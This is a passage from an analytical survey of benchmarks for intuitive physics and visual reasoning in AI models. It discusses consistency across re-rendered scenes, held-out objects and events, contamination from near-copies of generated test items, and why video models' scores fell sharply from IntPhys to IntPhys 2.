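Average accuracy can also hide how much a model's answers vary between renderings of the same design. A model that gets every rendering right for half the designs and none right for the rest averages 50%, and it handles some designs reliably. A model that gets half the renderings right for each design also averages 50%, but it may only be guessing.

The Debug set in IntPhys 2 tests for this with near-identical renderings that differ only in details like the clouds. It has five simple scenes with the usual four videos each, all rendered three times, for a total of 60 videos. A model gets credit only if it is right on all three versions.

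The chance score on this measure depends on how a model guesses. A model that guesses independently on each rendering will get all three right 12.5% of the time, while one that always answers "possible" will score 50%. The Debug set has only 20 groups of three, so each group is worth five percentage points, which makes the set better suited to finding problems than to ranking models.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to a larger and newer test. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, some in text and some with pictures, such as how many mugs in a photo have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three versions with different wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

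The best five of the 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

Some of this fall follows from arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). A fall from 97% to 86% therefore doesn't require any special weakness with variants. The fall still matters to anyone who needs the model to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions.

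WorldBench shows the same problem in measurements of gravity. When the larger version of Cosmos-2 continued real videos of thrown objects, the average gravity was 9.1 metres per second squared, close to the true value of 9.8. But the standard deviation was 4.2, so objects in some videos fell with about half the correct acceleration and in others with far too much.

Rendering the same design repeatedly adds little to the precision of an average, but it is the only way to measure this kind of instability. A designer can use most of the budget for new designs and render a random sample of them three or four times. The designer can then report the average together with the share of repeated designs that a model gets right every time, and the share expected if its mistakes were independent.

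## Should test scenes share objects and textures with training scenes?

The meaning of a test score depends partly on the model's training data. The IntPhys test uses only objects and textures from its training videos, which show nothing impossible. For a model trained on those videos, the test therefore contains new events but no new objects.

Sharing objects and textures makes failures easier to interpret. Suppose a model gives a low plausibility score to a video in which a striped cone rolls behind a screen and comes out again. If the training scenes had no striped cones, the model may have predicted that the cone would vanish, or it may only have predicted the stripes badly. Training on many striped cones makes the second explanation much less likely. Researchers who study infants take a similar precaution when they let babies get used to the swinging screen before the drawbridge test.

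Matched sets already give some protection against unfamiliar textures. Unfamiliar stripes, for example, raise the prediction error in both the possible and impossible videos, so they have little effect on the relative score, though they can make the absolute score worse. The first IntPhys networks depended on a separate network that turned pictures into masks. If that network had missed an unfamiliar shape, the rest of the system would have failed even if it predicted motion well.

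The drawback of reusing training objects in test scenes is that success doesn't show whether a model can handle new ones. A model could learn separately that the blue cube and the striped cone each come out from behind the screen, and do as well on IntPhys as a model that had learned a general rule about objects. Riochet and colleagues write that their method can probe generalisation "outside of the training distribution". In IntPhys, the impossible events are outside that distribution, but the objects are not.

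A designer can get the benefits of both choices by rendering every matched set twice, once with familiar objects and once with new ones, while keeping the paths, timing and camera the same. If a model detects 90% of the violations with familiar objects and 70% with new ones, the 90% shows that it can handle the events, and the 20-point gap measures the effect of unfamiliarity.

Sharing objects and textures between training and test scenes matters less for models that never train on IntPhys. V-JEPA, for example, learned from natural videos, so its high score can't come from memorising the benchmark's objects.

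### What is new in the test

A test scene can differ from the training scenes in several ways, and each supports a different claim about the model.

| What is new | Example | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random draw (held-out seeds) | New levels of the same video game | The model can handle more scenes from this program |
| The combination of familiar parts | Cubes in colours that only cylinders had in training | The model can recognise the parts separately, at least in the combinations tested |
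| The objects, textures or materials (held-out assets) | A teapot, after training on cubes and spheres | The model doesn't need to have seen these particular objects |
| The kind of event or task | A ball that vanishes, after training on videos where nothing does | What the model learned applies beyond the events in its training |

A test can be new in more than one of these ways. IntPhys, for example, uses held-out seeds and a new kind of event but keeps the objects familiar.

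### New scenes from the same program

Held-out seeds are the easiest split to make, because the program only needs new random numbers. Testing on them shows whether a model has memorised its training scenes, but not whether it relies on shortcuts. The training and test scenes come from the same distribution, so any cue that predicts the answer in one will predict it equally well in the other.

Two studies used video games to measure how many levels an agent has to train on before it does as well on new levels as on the ones it trained on. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* trained CoinRun agents with a small network and a deeper one, on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents completed.

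| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks completed nearly all of them but only two thirds of the new ones. At 4,000 levels, the gap was about two points for the deeper network and twelve for the small one. The number of levels needed to close the gap also depends on the game. In a maze game, the gap was still about twelve points at 16,000 levels and closed only at 128,000.

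Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and the agents needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap between training and test performance. In many of the games, performance on the training levels also improved once the training set was large enough, probably because easier levels helped the agents learn skills they could use on harder ones.

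Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order. The agents became good at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. But when the levels came in a random order, the agents showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to the game in general.

These numbers come from agents that learned by trial and error, so researchers can't use them to estimate how many videos a model needs for a test like IntPhys. But they can run the same check there by training a model on increasing numbers of scenes and plotting its scores on both the training scenes and new ones. If the two curves have not met, a low test score may only mean that the model trained on too few scenes.

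Later work showed that closing the gap between training and test performance proves little. For example, the CoinRun agents' habit of running right works as well on new levels as on old ones. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that benchmarks built purely by procedural generation are not a good way to make progress on generalisation. One problem is that a new seed changes every aspect of the scene at once, so researchers can't choose which ones to vary.

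### New combinations of familiar parts

CLEVR has only 96 kinds of object, made by combining three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours. Its ordinary training set has 70,000 pictures with three to ten objects each. If the pictures average six or seven objects, each kind appears more than 4,000 times. A good score on the ordinary test therefore doesn't show that a model could recognise a red cube if it had never seen one.

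*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) includes a version of its dataset called CoGenT (Compositional Generalization Test), which tests whether a model can handle new combinations of shape and colour. In condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In condition B, the two shapes swap colours. Spheres can have any colour in both conditions. Condition A contains 64 of the 96 kinds of object, so the other 32, which appear in condition B, are new to a model trained on condition A.

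The researchers trained their models on condition A. The best one named the colour of cubes and cylinders correctly 85% of the time in condition A and 51% in condition B. Every model named the colour of spheres about as well in condition B as in condition A, so the new combinations of shape and colour must have caused the fall.

Condition A contains a deliberate shortcut, because knowing that an object is a cube rules out four of the eight colours. A model that always relied on this shortcut would get the colour of every cube and cylinder wrong in condition B, while one that ignored shape would keep its score of 85%. The actual score of 51% suggests that the model used the visible colour, but that the object's shape often overrode it.

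On questions about material, the same model's accuracy on cubes and cylinders fell only from 90% to 81%, and the other models' accuracy didn't fall. Condition A includes metal cubes and red metal objects, but no red metal cubes. The models could apparently combine what they had learned about each, since neither shape nor colour predicted the material.

*Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018) reports that a later model scored 97.35% in condition A and 83.50% in condition B. These figures aren't comparable with the 85% and 51% because they cover all question types, including many that don't ask about colour. The model had no extra training on condition B, so the new combinations were still unfamiliar.

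### New objects and materials

*CLEVRTEX* (Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht, 2021) gives CLEVR-like scenes realistic surfaces, such as brick, fabric and forest floor. A model must divide each picture into its objects without having seen any labelled examples. The training pictures use 60 materials and four shapes: a cube, a sphere, a cylinder and a monkey's head. An extra test set of 10,000 pictures uses 25 other materials and four new shapes, including a teapot.

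Another extra test set, CAMO, uses only the original materials but camouflages the objects by giving everything in a picture, including the background, the same material. Only light, shadow and perspective show where the objects are.

The table below shows how well the regions found by four of the better models overlap with the true regions. A score of 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | Ordinary test | New materials and shapes | Camouflaged objects |
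|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 42.3 | 40.8 | 17.6 |
| DTI | 33.8 | 32.6 | 27.5 |
| IODINE | 29.2 | 26.3 | 17.5 |
| Slot Attention | 22.6 | 21.0 | 19.8 |

The new materials and shapes made little difference, but GNM lost more than half its score on the camouflaged scenes. Karazija and colleagues found that many of the models mostly picked out patches of consistent colour, which sometimes coincided with objects. New materials also form patches that stand out from the background, so a model that relies on such patches can still handle them. Held-out assets can show that a model doesn't depend on particular materials, but they don't rule out a shortcut that also works with the new ones.

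The models also redraw each picture, and the new assets had a large effect on this. GNM's average error rose from 383 to 626, because it redrew the new objects with materials and shapes from its training scenes. It had memorised the training assets to some extent, but this barely affected how well it found the objects. All the scores are low (GNM scored 59.9 on plain CLEVR scenes), so the small falls don't show that the models would transfer well if they did the original task well.

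### New events

Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, tested a model called PLATO on both new events and new objects. PLATO keeps a separate description of each object in a video and predicts the descriptions for the next frame. They trained it on generated videos of objects moving and interacting, and the equivalent of 28 hours of video was enough for it to detect violations of physics reliably.

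The researchers' own test covers five principles, including that objects persist and that they can't pass through each other. For each principle, the test has 5,000 sets of two possible and two impossible videos. The objects resemble those in the training videos, but the training videos never show the specific events in the test. PLATO detected violations of all five principles. Versions that used a single description for the whole scene did no better than chance, including one with about four million more parameters in the part that makes predictions.

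Piloto and colleagues then tested PLATO, without further training, on ADEPT, a set of videos from another research group. PLATO's prediction error was still higher for impossible events than for possible ones. This supports a broader claim than a good score on held-out seeds, because the objects, the events and the program that made the videos were all new. If PLATO had failed, it would have been hard to tell which of these changes had caused the failure.

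However, the dataset gave the main version of PLATO the true outline of every object and a record of which outline belonged to which object from frame to frame. IntPhys shuffles its outlines in every frame so that models can't use such a record. Because it had the outlines, PLATO didn't have to separate unfamiliar objects from their background. The ADEPT result is therefore better evidence that PLATO's predictions about motion apply to new objects than that it could find those objects by itself.

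Designers can also keep whole tasks hidden. For a 2020 competition, described in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the organisers made four new games to evaluate the entries, in addition to the 16 public games in Procgen. Entrants could adjust their methods to the public games but not to the hidden ones. Because the organisers both trained and tested agents on the new games, the results show how well a training method works on a new game, not how well an already trained agent would play it.

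### When anyone can run the generator

All these comparisons require knowing what a model trained on, which the developers of many large models don't publish. If a test's generator is public, anyone can use it to make unlimited near-copies of the test scenes, and some of these may end up in training data. A newly rendered scene may differ from thousands of training scenes only in the colour of a ball, even though no model has seen its exact pixels.

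Clarke, Karn and colleagues studied this problem in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) using CLADDER, a public program that writes yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. They generated 9,866 new questions so that no model could have memorised them. Four open language models at first scored between 52% and 64%. All four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 other questions from the generator, and above 94% after training on 16,000.

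The models could have learned causal reasoning from these examples, but they could also score well without it. A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, scored 87% using only superficial features of the questions. For instance, many questions about the effect of a treatment can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". The generator produces these patterns, so they reappear in every new batch of questions.

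Clarke and colleagues think that the leading commercial models also learned such patterns from CLADDER data. When they deleted the background and the description of what causes what, which formal causal reasoning requires, five such models lost at most 4.2 points of accuracy. Leading models also scored close to 50% on CounterBench, a similar test from another group, but the random forest scored 79.1%, so the commercial models can't have been relying on the same cues as the forest. Their explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without the training data.

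### What near-copies do to scores

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of near-copies directly, but only in language models. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other, even if the wording is completely different. Soft contamination is training on such duplicates.

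In one experiment, researchers trained Olmo 3, an open language model, on near-copies of half the puzzles in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy on that half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Its accuracy on the other half rose just as much, although it had not been trained on near-copies of those puzzles. On TrueDetective, a related test, its accuracy stayed at about 28%. Training on texts that were similar to the puzzles but didn't duplicate them had almost no effect.

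The researchers then tried a more realistic rate of duplication, based on their estimate that about four in every 10,000 examples in Olmo 3's training data duplicate any given problem in a popular programming benchmark. To match this rate for MuSR, they made four near-copies of each of 125 puzzles and mixed these 500 into a training set of 10,000 examples. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 puzzles than the same models trained without near-copies. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the model without near-copies getting worse during training.

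The effect of training on near-copies varied a lot between benchmarks. Near-copies of logic puzzles from the ZebraLogic benchmark barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Near-copies of programming problems improved scores on the rest of the benchmark they came from. They also raised the score on a related benchmark from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model had learned something that carried over. Olmo 3's score on TrueDetective stayed flat, but this is weak evidence that nothing carried over from MuSR, because the model was close to guessing on that test throughout.

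A scene generator makes near-copies by design, since a new seed changes the colours and the camera angle but not the task. If vision models behave as the language models did on MuSR, training on scenes from a public generator would raise their scores on new seeds but not on other tests of the same ability. Because the results are mixed, the size of this effect for videos is hard to predict.

Removing near-copies from the training data is difficult. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several standard filters, most of which look for matching text, and each removed at most 6.5% of the duplicates the team had found. A filter that looked for matching pixels would also tend to miss a scene rendered again from a different angle. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second test of the same ability, on which the model already scores well above chance. For object permanence, this could be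 a test from a different generator. If only the score on the first test rises, the model has probably learned patterns specific to the first test's generator.

### Private code, withheld answers and fresh scenes

IntPhys, IntPhys 2 and TRAPSBench, a newer video benchmark, each try to limit this problem in a different way.

The public IntPhys code from bootphon leaves out the test scenes, so they are hard to copy exactly. The developers also keep the test answers private, and researchers must submit their plausibility scores to a website that calculates the errors. But the objects and textures are public, as are 1,080 development videos that show what the test looks like. Someone could imitate the occluded scenes by generating possible videos and switching from one to another while the screen hides everything. Private code also makes it harder for outsiders to look for shortcuts in the test.

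In IntPhys 2, Bordes and colleagues released the videos of all 86 held-out scenes but withheld the labels that mark which events are possible. They write that solving this set will "truly mean that a model understands intuitive physics" in complex settings. Withholding the labels keeps the answers from leaking into training data by accident, but most people could easily watch the 344 videos and write down the answers themselves.

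It also doesn't keep the videos themselves out of training data, but training on them may not help a model that learns by predicting what comes next. The videos show impossible events as often as possible ones, so the training would probably make the impossible events less surprising and lower the model's score.

Researchers withheld test answers well before IntPhys 2. *On transfer learning using a MAC model variant* (2018) notes that the two CoGenT test sets, with about 150,000 questions each, come without answers. Researchers who want to score their own models have to use a separate validation set, which is the source of the 97.35% and 83.50% figures.

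*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses fresh scenes to test whether vision-language models report when a question is unanswerable. It has 1,404 matched pairs, each with an answerable version and an unanswerable one. In some unanswerable versions, a wall hides the outcome. In others, the video stops while something unpredictable, such as a tumbling die, is still in motion. In the rest, the video is unchanged but the question has no answer.

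Pramono and colleagues write that generated scenes are "novel by construction", which reduces the risk that a model has already trained on them. This holds for models trained before the benchmark came out, but the benchmark is now public, so later models may train on its videos or on imitations of them.

Such a model could learn to answer "I don't know" whenever a video ends before the outcome. This rule would work well in this benchmark because, when the unanswerable video stops early, its answerable partner shows the outcome. Outside the benchmark, the rule would often be wrong. If a video stops just after someone drops a ball, it's still clear that the ball will hit the floor.

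The scores so far give little reason to think that models have learned this rule. The benchmark's main score is

accuracy × max(0, correct abstentions − false abstentions),

where accuracy is the share of answerable questions that the model gets right, and the other two terms are the shares of unanswerable and answerable questions on which it declines to answer. A perfect model would score 1, and one that always or never abstains would score 0. The best of 16 models scored 0.292. When the instructions told the models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the best score rose to 0.568. Since one added instruction had such a large effect, training on even a small number of near-copies might raise the scores considerably.

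A designer could combine these methods by publishing a generator with most of the objects and events and keeping the rest for a private test. Other researchers could use the generator to train models and look for shortcuts, but they couldn't copy the objects and events in the private test.

Clarke and colleagues suggest always comparing large models with a simpler model trained on the generator's output if the whole generator is public. On CLADDER, a random forest scored 87%, about the same as current language models, so their scores are not good evidence of causal reasoning.

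## Does success on generated scenes carry over to richer ones?

IntPhys 2, which Bordes and colleagues released in 2025, uses the same method as IntPhys and can serve as a second test of the same abilities. V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98.3% of IntPhys pairs but in only 53.75% of IntPhys 2 pairs. Several things changed between the two tests, so the cause of the drop is hard to isolate.

### What IntPhys 2 changed

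IntPhys 2 has 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each. Three of its four principles correspond to the blocks of IntPhys. The fourth is solidity, the principle that objects can't pass through one another. Every scene involves an occlusion, whereas half of the IntPhys scenarios show the violation in plain view.

Bordes and colleagues built the scenes in Unreal Engine from bought scenery and objects, with realistic shadows and lighting. In some videos, the camera stays still while something such as a cup covers an object. In others, the camera moves away or goes behind a wall, then returns. The main part of the test has three levels of difficulty. The easy scenes have a tiled floor, a plain sky and brightly coloured shapes. The hard ones have busy backgrounds and realistic objects such as suitcases, sometimes with leaves moving in front of the camera.

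The videos still come in sets of four, which combine two contexts with two outcomes. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick in it:

| | Ball changes direction | Ball rolls straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the path | Possible | Impossible |
| No brick | Impossible | Possible |

A model that knows only the context or only the outcome can't do better than chance.

The frames in IntPhys 2 are probably not matched as exactly as those in IntPhys. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) calls the pairs "pixel-to-pixel aligned", but in the Debug set the clouds move slightly when a scene is rendered again. IntPhys 2 also uses compressed video, whereas IntPhys stores separate images. If each video in a set was rendered separately, the shared frames will differ slightly, and adding up frame scores will no longer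 produce an exact tie. The tie also requires that no frame show both the context and the outcome. If the brick were in view while the ball rolled away beyond it, a single frame would give the answer.

Most models scored so close to chance that these gaps can't have helped them much. The small differences may have hurt more than they helped, by adding noise that decided which video in a pair got the higher surprise score.

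Bordes and colleagues kept the test small to avoid repetitive scenes and because they worried that a large public set would make it easier to train on the test or overfit to it. Computing time was not a constraint, since rendering all the videos took one hour.

### How far the scores fell

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%. VideoMAEv2 is a network that learned to fill in missing parts of videos pixel by pixel. The last column covers the scenes with private labels.

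| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main part | IntPhys 2, private labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The first four models had to pick the impossible video in each pair. People and Gemini judged videos one at a time, which is harder, so the gap between people and the prediction models is wider than the difference in their scores. Gemini's score did not fall, because it was already low on IntPhys.

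Most of the scores on the main part are the best of about a dozen runs, so luck may have raised them. A model that guessed on all 506 pairs would average 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The best of twelve independent rounds of guessing would average about 53.6%. V-JEPA's 53.75% is about what luck would produce, although runs of one model with different settings aren't fully independent. V-JEPA 2's 57.5% is probably too high to be luck alone.

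A model's score on IntPhys was a poor predictor of its score on IntPhys 2. Cosmos beat VideoMAEv2 by 26 points on IntPhys but lost to it by four on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA beat its successor by 11 points on IntPhys but lost to it by four on IntPhys 2. However, the IntPhys 2 scores are so close to chance that their order depends largely on luck.

### Cameras and realism

Leaving out the visible violations could account for part of the fall. If half of the IntPhys pairs involved occlusion and each model made all its mistakes on those, Cosmos would have been right on only 71% of the occluded pairs and V-JEPA 2 on 74%. But V-JEPA would still have been right on 96.6%, so it must have detected hidden violations in IntPhys.

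Moving cameras are another obvious suspect, but the results by camera type don't support this.

| | Fixed camera, 208 pairs | Moving camera, 298 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 51.9 | 56.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 55.8 | 58.7 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 54.8 | 53.7 |
| Cosmos | 51.0 | 48.3 |

Bordes and colleagues list these figures as results for the principle that objects keep their shape, which they call immutability, but the figures appear to cover all four principles. VideoMAEv2's 54.81% with a fixed camera matches 114 of all 208 fixed-camera pairs. It can't be a result for the 52 fixed-camera immutability pairs alone, because 54.81% of 52 is 28.5, which isn't a whole number of pairs. For V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos, combining the two columns also gives their overall scores.

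Moving cameras do not seem to explain V-JEPA's fall from about 98%, because it scored only 51.9% with fixed cameras, with a margin of error of about seven points. It scored 4.5 points higher with moving cameras, but this is weaker evidence because the gap could be chance and the two groups of scenes showed different events. People did slightly better with fixed cameras on all four principles.

Realism doesn't explain the fall either. V-JEPA scored 52.0% on the easy scenes, 53.0% on the medium ones and 57.4% on the hard ones, and V-JEPA 2 scored 54.0%, 58.5% and 59.4%. There are only about 50 easy pairs, so the upward trend may be luck, but a model that needed plain scenes should have done far better on the easy ones. V-JEPA learned from natural videos, so realistic scenery may be more familiar to it than coloured blocks. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 64.4% on the easy scenes to 54.5% on the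 hard ones, as one would expect if realism mattered.

### Memory

Objects stay hidden for longer in IntPhys 2 than in IntPhys. V-JEPA did best with windows of 16 frames at six frames per second, or about 2.7 seconds. If a ball stays behind a cup for four seconds, the window no longer includes any frame that shows the ball when the cup moves away. Bordes and colleagues write that such a short window makes most of the test impossible.

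A longer window didn't solve the problem. V-JEPA did no better with 32 or 48 frames, and V-JEPA 2 did best with 48 frames, or eight seconds, but still reached only 57.5%. In the simple scene described earlier, the researchers had spaced V-JEPA's frames widely enough to include the ball, almost 200 frames before it should have reappeared, yet V-JEPA showed no extra surprise when it was missing. Most of the language models did worse with more frames. The models may therefore receive the evidence they need but fail to use it after a long gap.

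Memory is the explanation that fits these results best, but nobody has tested it directly here. Bordes and colleagues compare how long occlusions last in different benchmarks, but they don't report scores by length of occlusion. With a generator, one could easily render the same scene with the cup covering the ball for half a second, then for one, two, four and eight seconds. If memory is the problem, the score should start high and fall as the time increases. If V-JEPA is already near chance at half a second, something else is the cause. Lengthening the occlusions in IntPhys would show whether V-JEPA still scores 98% in a plain scene when objects are hidden for longer.

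V-JEPA's success on IntPhys may also have depended on the plainness of the scenes, where a missing ball can cause the largest change in prediction error. In IntPhys 2, a rolling ball or a swaying leaf also causes errors, and averaging the error over the whole video before comparing a pair dilutes the effect of a brief violation. Su and colleagues plotted the errors of three V-JEPA models on two pairs and found that the curves for the possible and impossible videos were almost the same, so a little noise could decide which average was higher. On this account, V-JEPA need not have used a shortcut in IntPhys. It may respond to the violations themselves, but too weakly for the effect to show among other sources of error.

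### Later attempts on IntPhys 2

Su and colleagues tested whether the models had learned from the wrong kind of video. They trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn by three children aged 6 to 32 months, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2. A VideoMAE model trained on the same recordings scored 53%, and a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54%. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52% in their evaluation, 5.5 points below its score in the original paper.

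The researchers conclude that visual data alone may not be enough, and suggest adding data about a child's own movements. The results are compatible with this but give it little support, because the test can't distinguish better training data from worse when every model scores near chance. The recordings are also short compared with a childhood, as the researchers acknowledge. At 12 waking hours a day, 472 hours is about 39 days. None of the models were trained on movement data, so the suggestion remains untested.

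A model's internal features could contain information about physics that doesn't show up in its prediction errors. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, looked for such information in three video generators, which make videos by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They ran this process backwards on existing videos and recorded the networks' internal states along the way. They then trained a linear classifier on the states from 60% of the videos to tell whether a video was physically possible, and tested it on the rest.

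The best generator, WAN, averaged 81.3% across IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71.4% for a version of V-JEPA 2 tested in the same way. On IntPhys 2, all the models scored between about 55% and 68% on each of the four principles, and WAN was no longer the best generator. The drop on IntPhys 2 therefore doesn't depend on scoring models by prediction error.

The 55% to 68% is a rough estimate of what the models have learned, and it could be too high or too low. The classifier learned from labelled examples of impossible events, so it could have picked up cues specific to the benchmark, which would raise the scores. But it received only one average over all the places and moments in a video, and a ball that vanishes in one corner may barely change that average, which would lower them.

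Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, report a score of 93.3% on IntPhys 2, close to the human 96.4%, by combining four networks trained only on still images. Each network turns every frame into a list of numbers, and the researchers measured how unevenly this list changes during the video. In each pair of videos, they classed the one with the more uneven changes as impossible. Each network alone scored between 59% and 62%.

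They describe the combination as trusting whichever network is most confident, but the result looks more like the share of pairs that at least one network got right. Four coin flips would score 93.75% on that measure, since all four are wrong only one time in 16. Nobody could use such a rule on a new video, because choosing the right network would require knowing the answer. The figures for single networks are also inconsistent. One network scores 61.7% overall but between 50% and 53% on each of the easy, medium and hard scenes. The 93.3% is therefore not good evidence that the method solves IntPhys 2.

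The language models in the original results, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now well behind the best ones, so their scores don't show what current models can do. Newer models do well on some realistic videos. *VGenST-Bench* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,200 clips, with questions about things such as movement, order and viewpoint. GPT-5.4 scored 82.7% and Gemini 3 Flash 85.6%, compared with 99.0% for people. The clips contain no deliberate violations of physics, so these scores don't predict how the same models would do on IntPhys 2.

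Park and colleagues made their clips with video generators because they think rendered scenes look too different from the footage models learn from. These clips lack the exact labels a simulator provides, and two people had to check every one. Using video generators to test physics would also be risky, because they can make physical mistakes in a clip meant to show a possible event.

### Real footage

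The filmed pairs in InfLevel test whether models can detect violations of continuity, solidity and gravity. Bordes and colleagues mention earlier results in which models did well on one of its tasks but scored close to chance on others, a difference that an average over the whole benchmark would not show.

Every model that Esmati and colleagues tested did better on InfLevel's real footage than on IntPhys 2's rendered scenes. This is further evidence that realism was not the main obstacle. InfLevel also has shorter occlusions, which fits the memory explanation.

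Lighting differences within InfLevel's pairs could have helped the classifiers. Esmati and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the compressed videos that the generators take as input, and it scored 50%. This makes a simple brightness cue unlikely, but a generator's later layers could still bring out a subtler one. Filming a few scenes and rendering close copies, with the same objects, paths and timing, could separate the effect of real footage from everything else.

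### Training on simple shapes

Generated scenes can also be useful for training, even if they look nothing like real footage. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Transferable Temporal Primitives for Video Reasoning via Synthetic Videos*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, on videos of plain geometric shapes drawn with a charting library. The short videos come with questions about properties such as direction, speed or the number of collisions. The longer ones include shell games and sliding puzzles, in which the model must work out a hidden state from a series of moves.

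The model was first trained on about 6,700 generated examples with worked reasoning, mixed with 1,000 questions about real videos. It was then trained on about 7,000 more generated questions, with rewards for correct answers. The table shows some of its scores on real-video benchmarks. For the first two, an answer counts as correct if its time span overlaps enough with the true one.

| Benchmark | What it asks about | Before | After |
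|---|---|---|---|
| RexTime | When something happens | 26.2 | 38.8 |
| Charades-STA | When something happens | 65.1 | 73.7 |
| TOMATO | Changes over time | 32.1 | 36.7 |
| Video-MME | Videos in general | 60.9 | 62.0 |
| Minerva | Complex reasoning | 32.5 | 32.8 |

The largest gains were in finding when an event happens. Some of this improvement may come from practice in giving times, because the worked reasoning was full of timestamps. On RexTime, Jiang and colleagues found that the score rose only from 12.9% to 16.3% under a stricter overlap requirement.

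Other results suggest that the model also learned something about motion. Training only on scenes about direction, speed and paths raised its score on questions about moving objects in MVBench, another benchmark, from 70.1% to 74.3%. Training only on scenes about hidden states raised it to 71.2%. The hidden-state scenes helped more on TOMATO, raising the score to 35.9%, compared with 33.8% for the motion scenes. Practice with a certain answer format wouldn't easily produce this pattern. The 1,000 real videos don't explain the gains either, because a version trained only on generated videos improved by about as much on complex reasoning.

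In the same study, training on 165,000 examples with reasoning written by other AI models lowered the score on TOMATO from 32.1% to 28.2%. Jiang and colleagues found many mistakes in that reasoning, such as wrong descriptions of motion. The comparison is therefore better evidence that exact labels help than that generated pictures do.

These results show that a model can learn skills from generated scenes and use them on real ones, but not that a high score on a generated test predicts a high score on real footage. To find out, researchers would have to run many models on both kinds of test and see whether the same ones do well.

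### What a failure can show

A generated test can be useful even if success on it doesn't carry over to richer scenes. A model that can keep track of hidden objects in general should be able to track a single ball behind a single cup, so failing that test is evidence against the general ability, however plain the scene is. Passing it shows only that the model can handle scenes of that kind.

This argument works only if nothing else in the test caused the failure. Cosmos scored at chance on IntPhys when Bordes and colleagues measured its prediction errors in pixels, but about 85% when they measured the errors in its internal representation. Anyone who saw only the pixel result would have wrongly concluded that Cosmos couldn't detect the violations.

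The cause of a model's failure is easier to find in a simple scene. Cosmos compresses the opening frames of a video before it predicts what comes next, and Bordes and colleagues turned the compressed frames of one Debug scene back into pictures. At two frames per second, the ball disappeared from those pictures while it was still visible in the original. Cosmos had lost the ball before anything hid it, so its failure to predict the ball's return is weak evidence about whether it understands that hidden objects persist. The researchers suggest that the ball may have been too small for the compression to preserve. Rendering the same scene with a larger ball would test this.

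## How can one check what a score is based on?

A model can pass or fail a test for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. It might rate an impossible video as less plausible because a leaf in the background swayed oddly, and get the same score as a model that responded to the missing ball. To find the cause, researchers can remove part of the input, check where and when the prediction error rises, or vary the physics of a scene independently of its motion and appearance.

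### Removing part of the input

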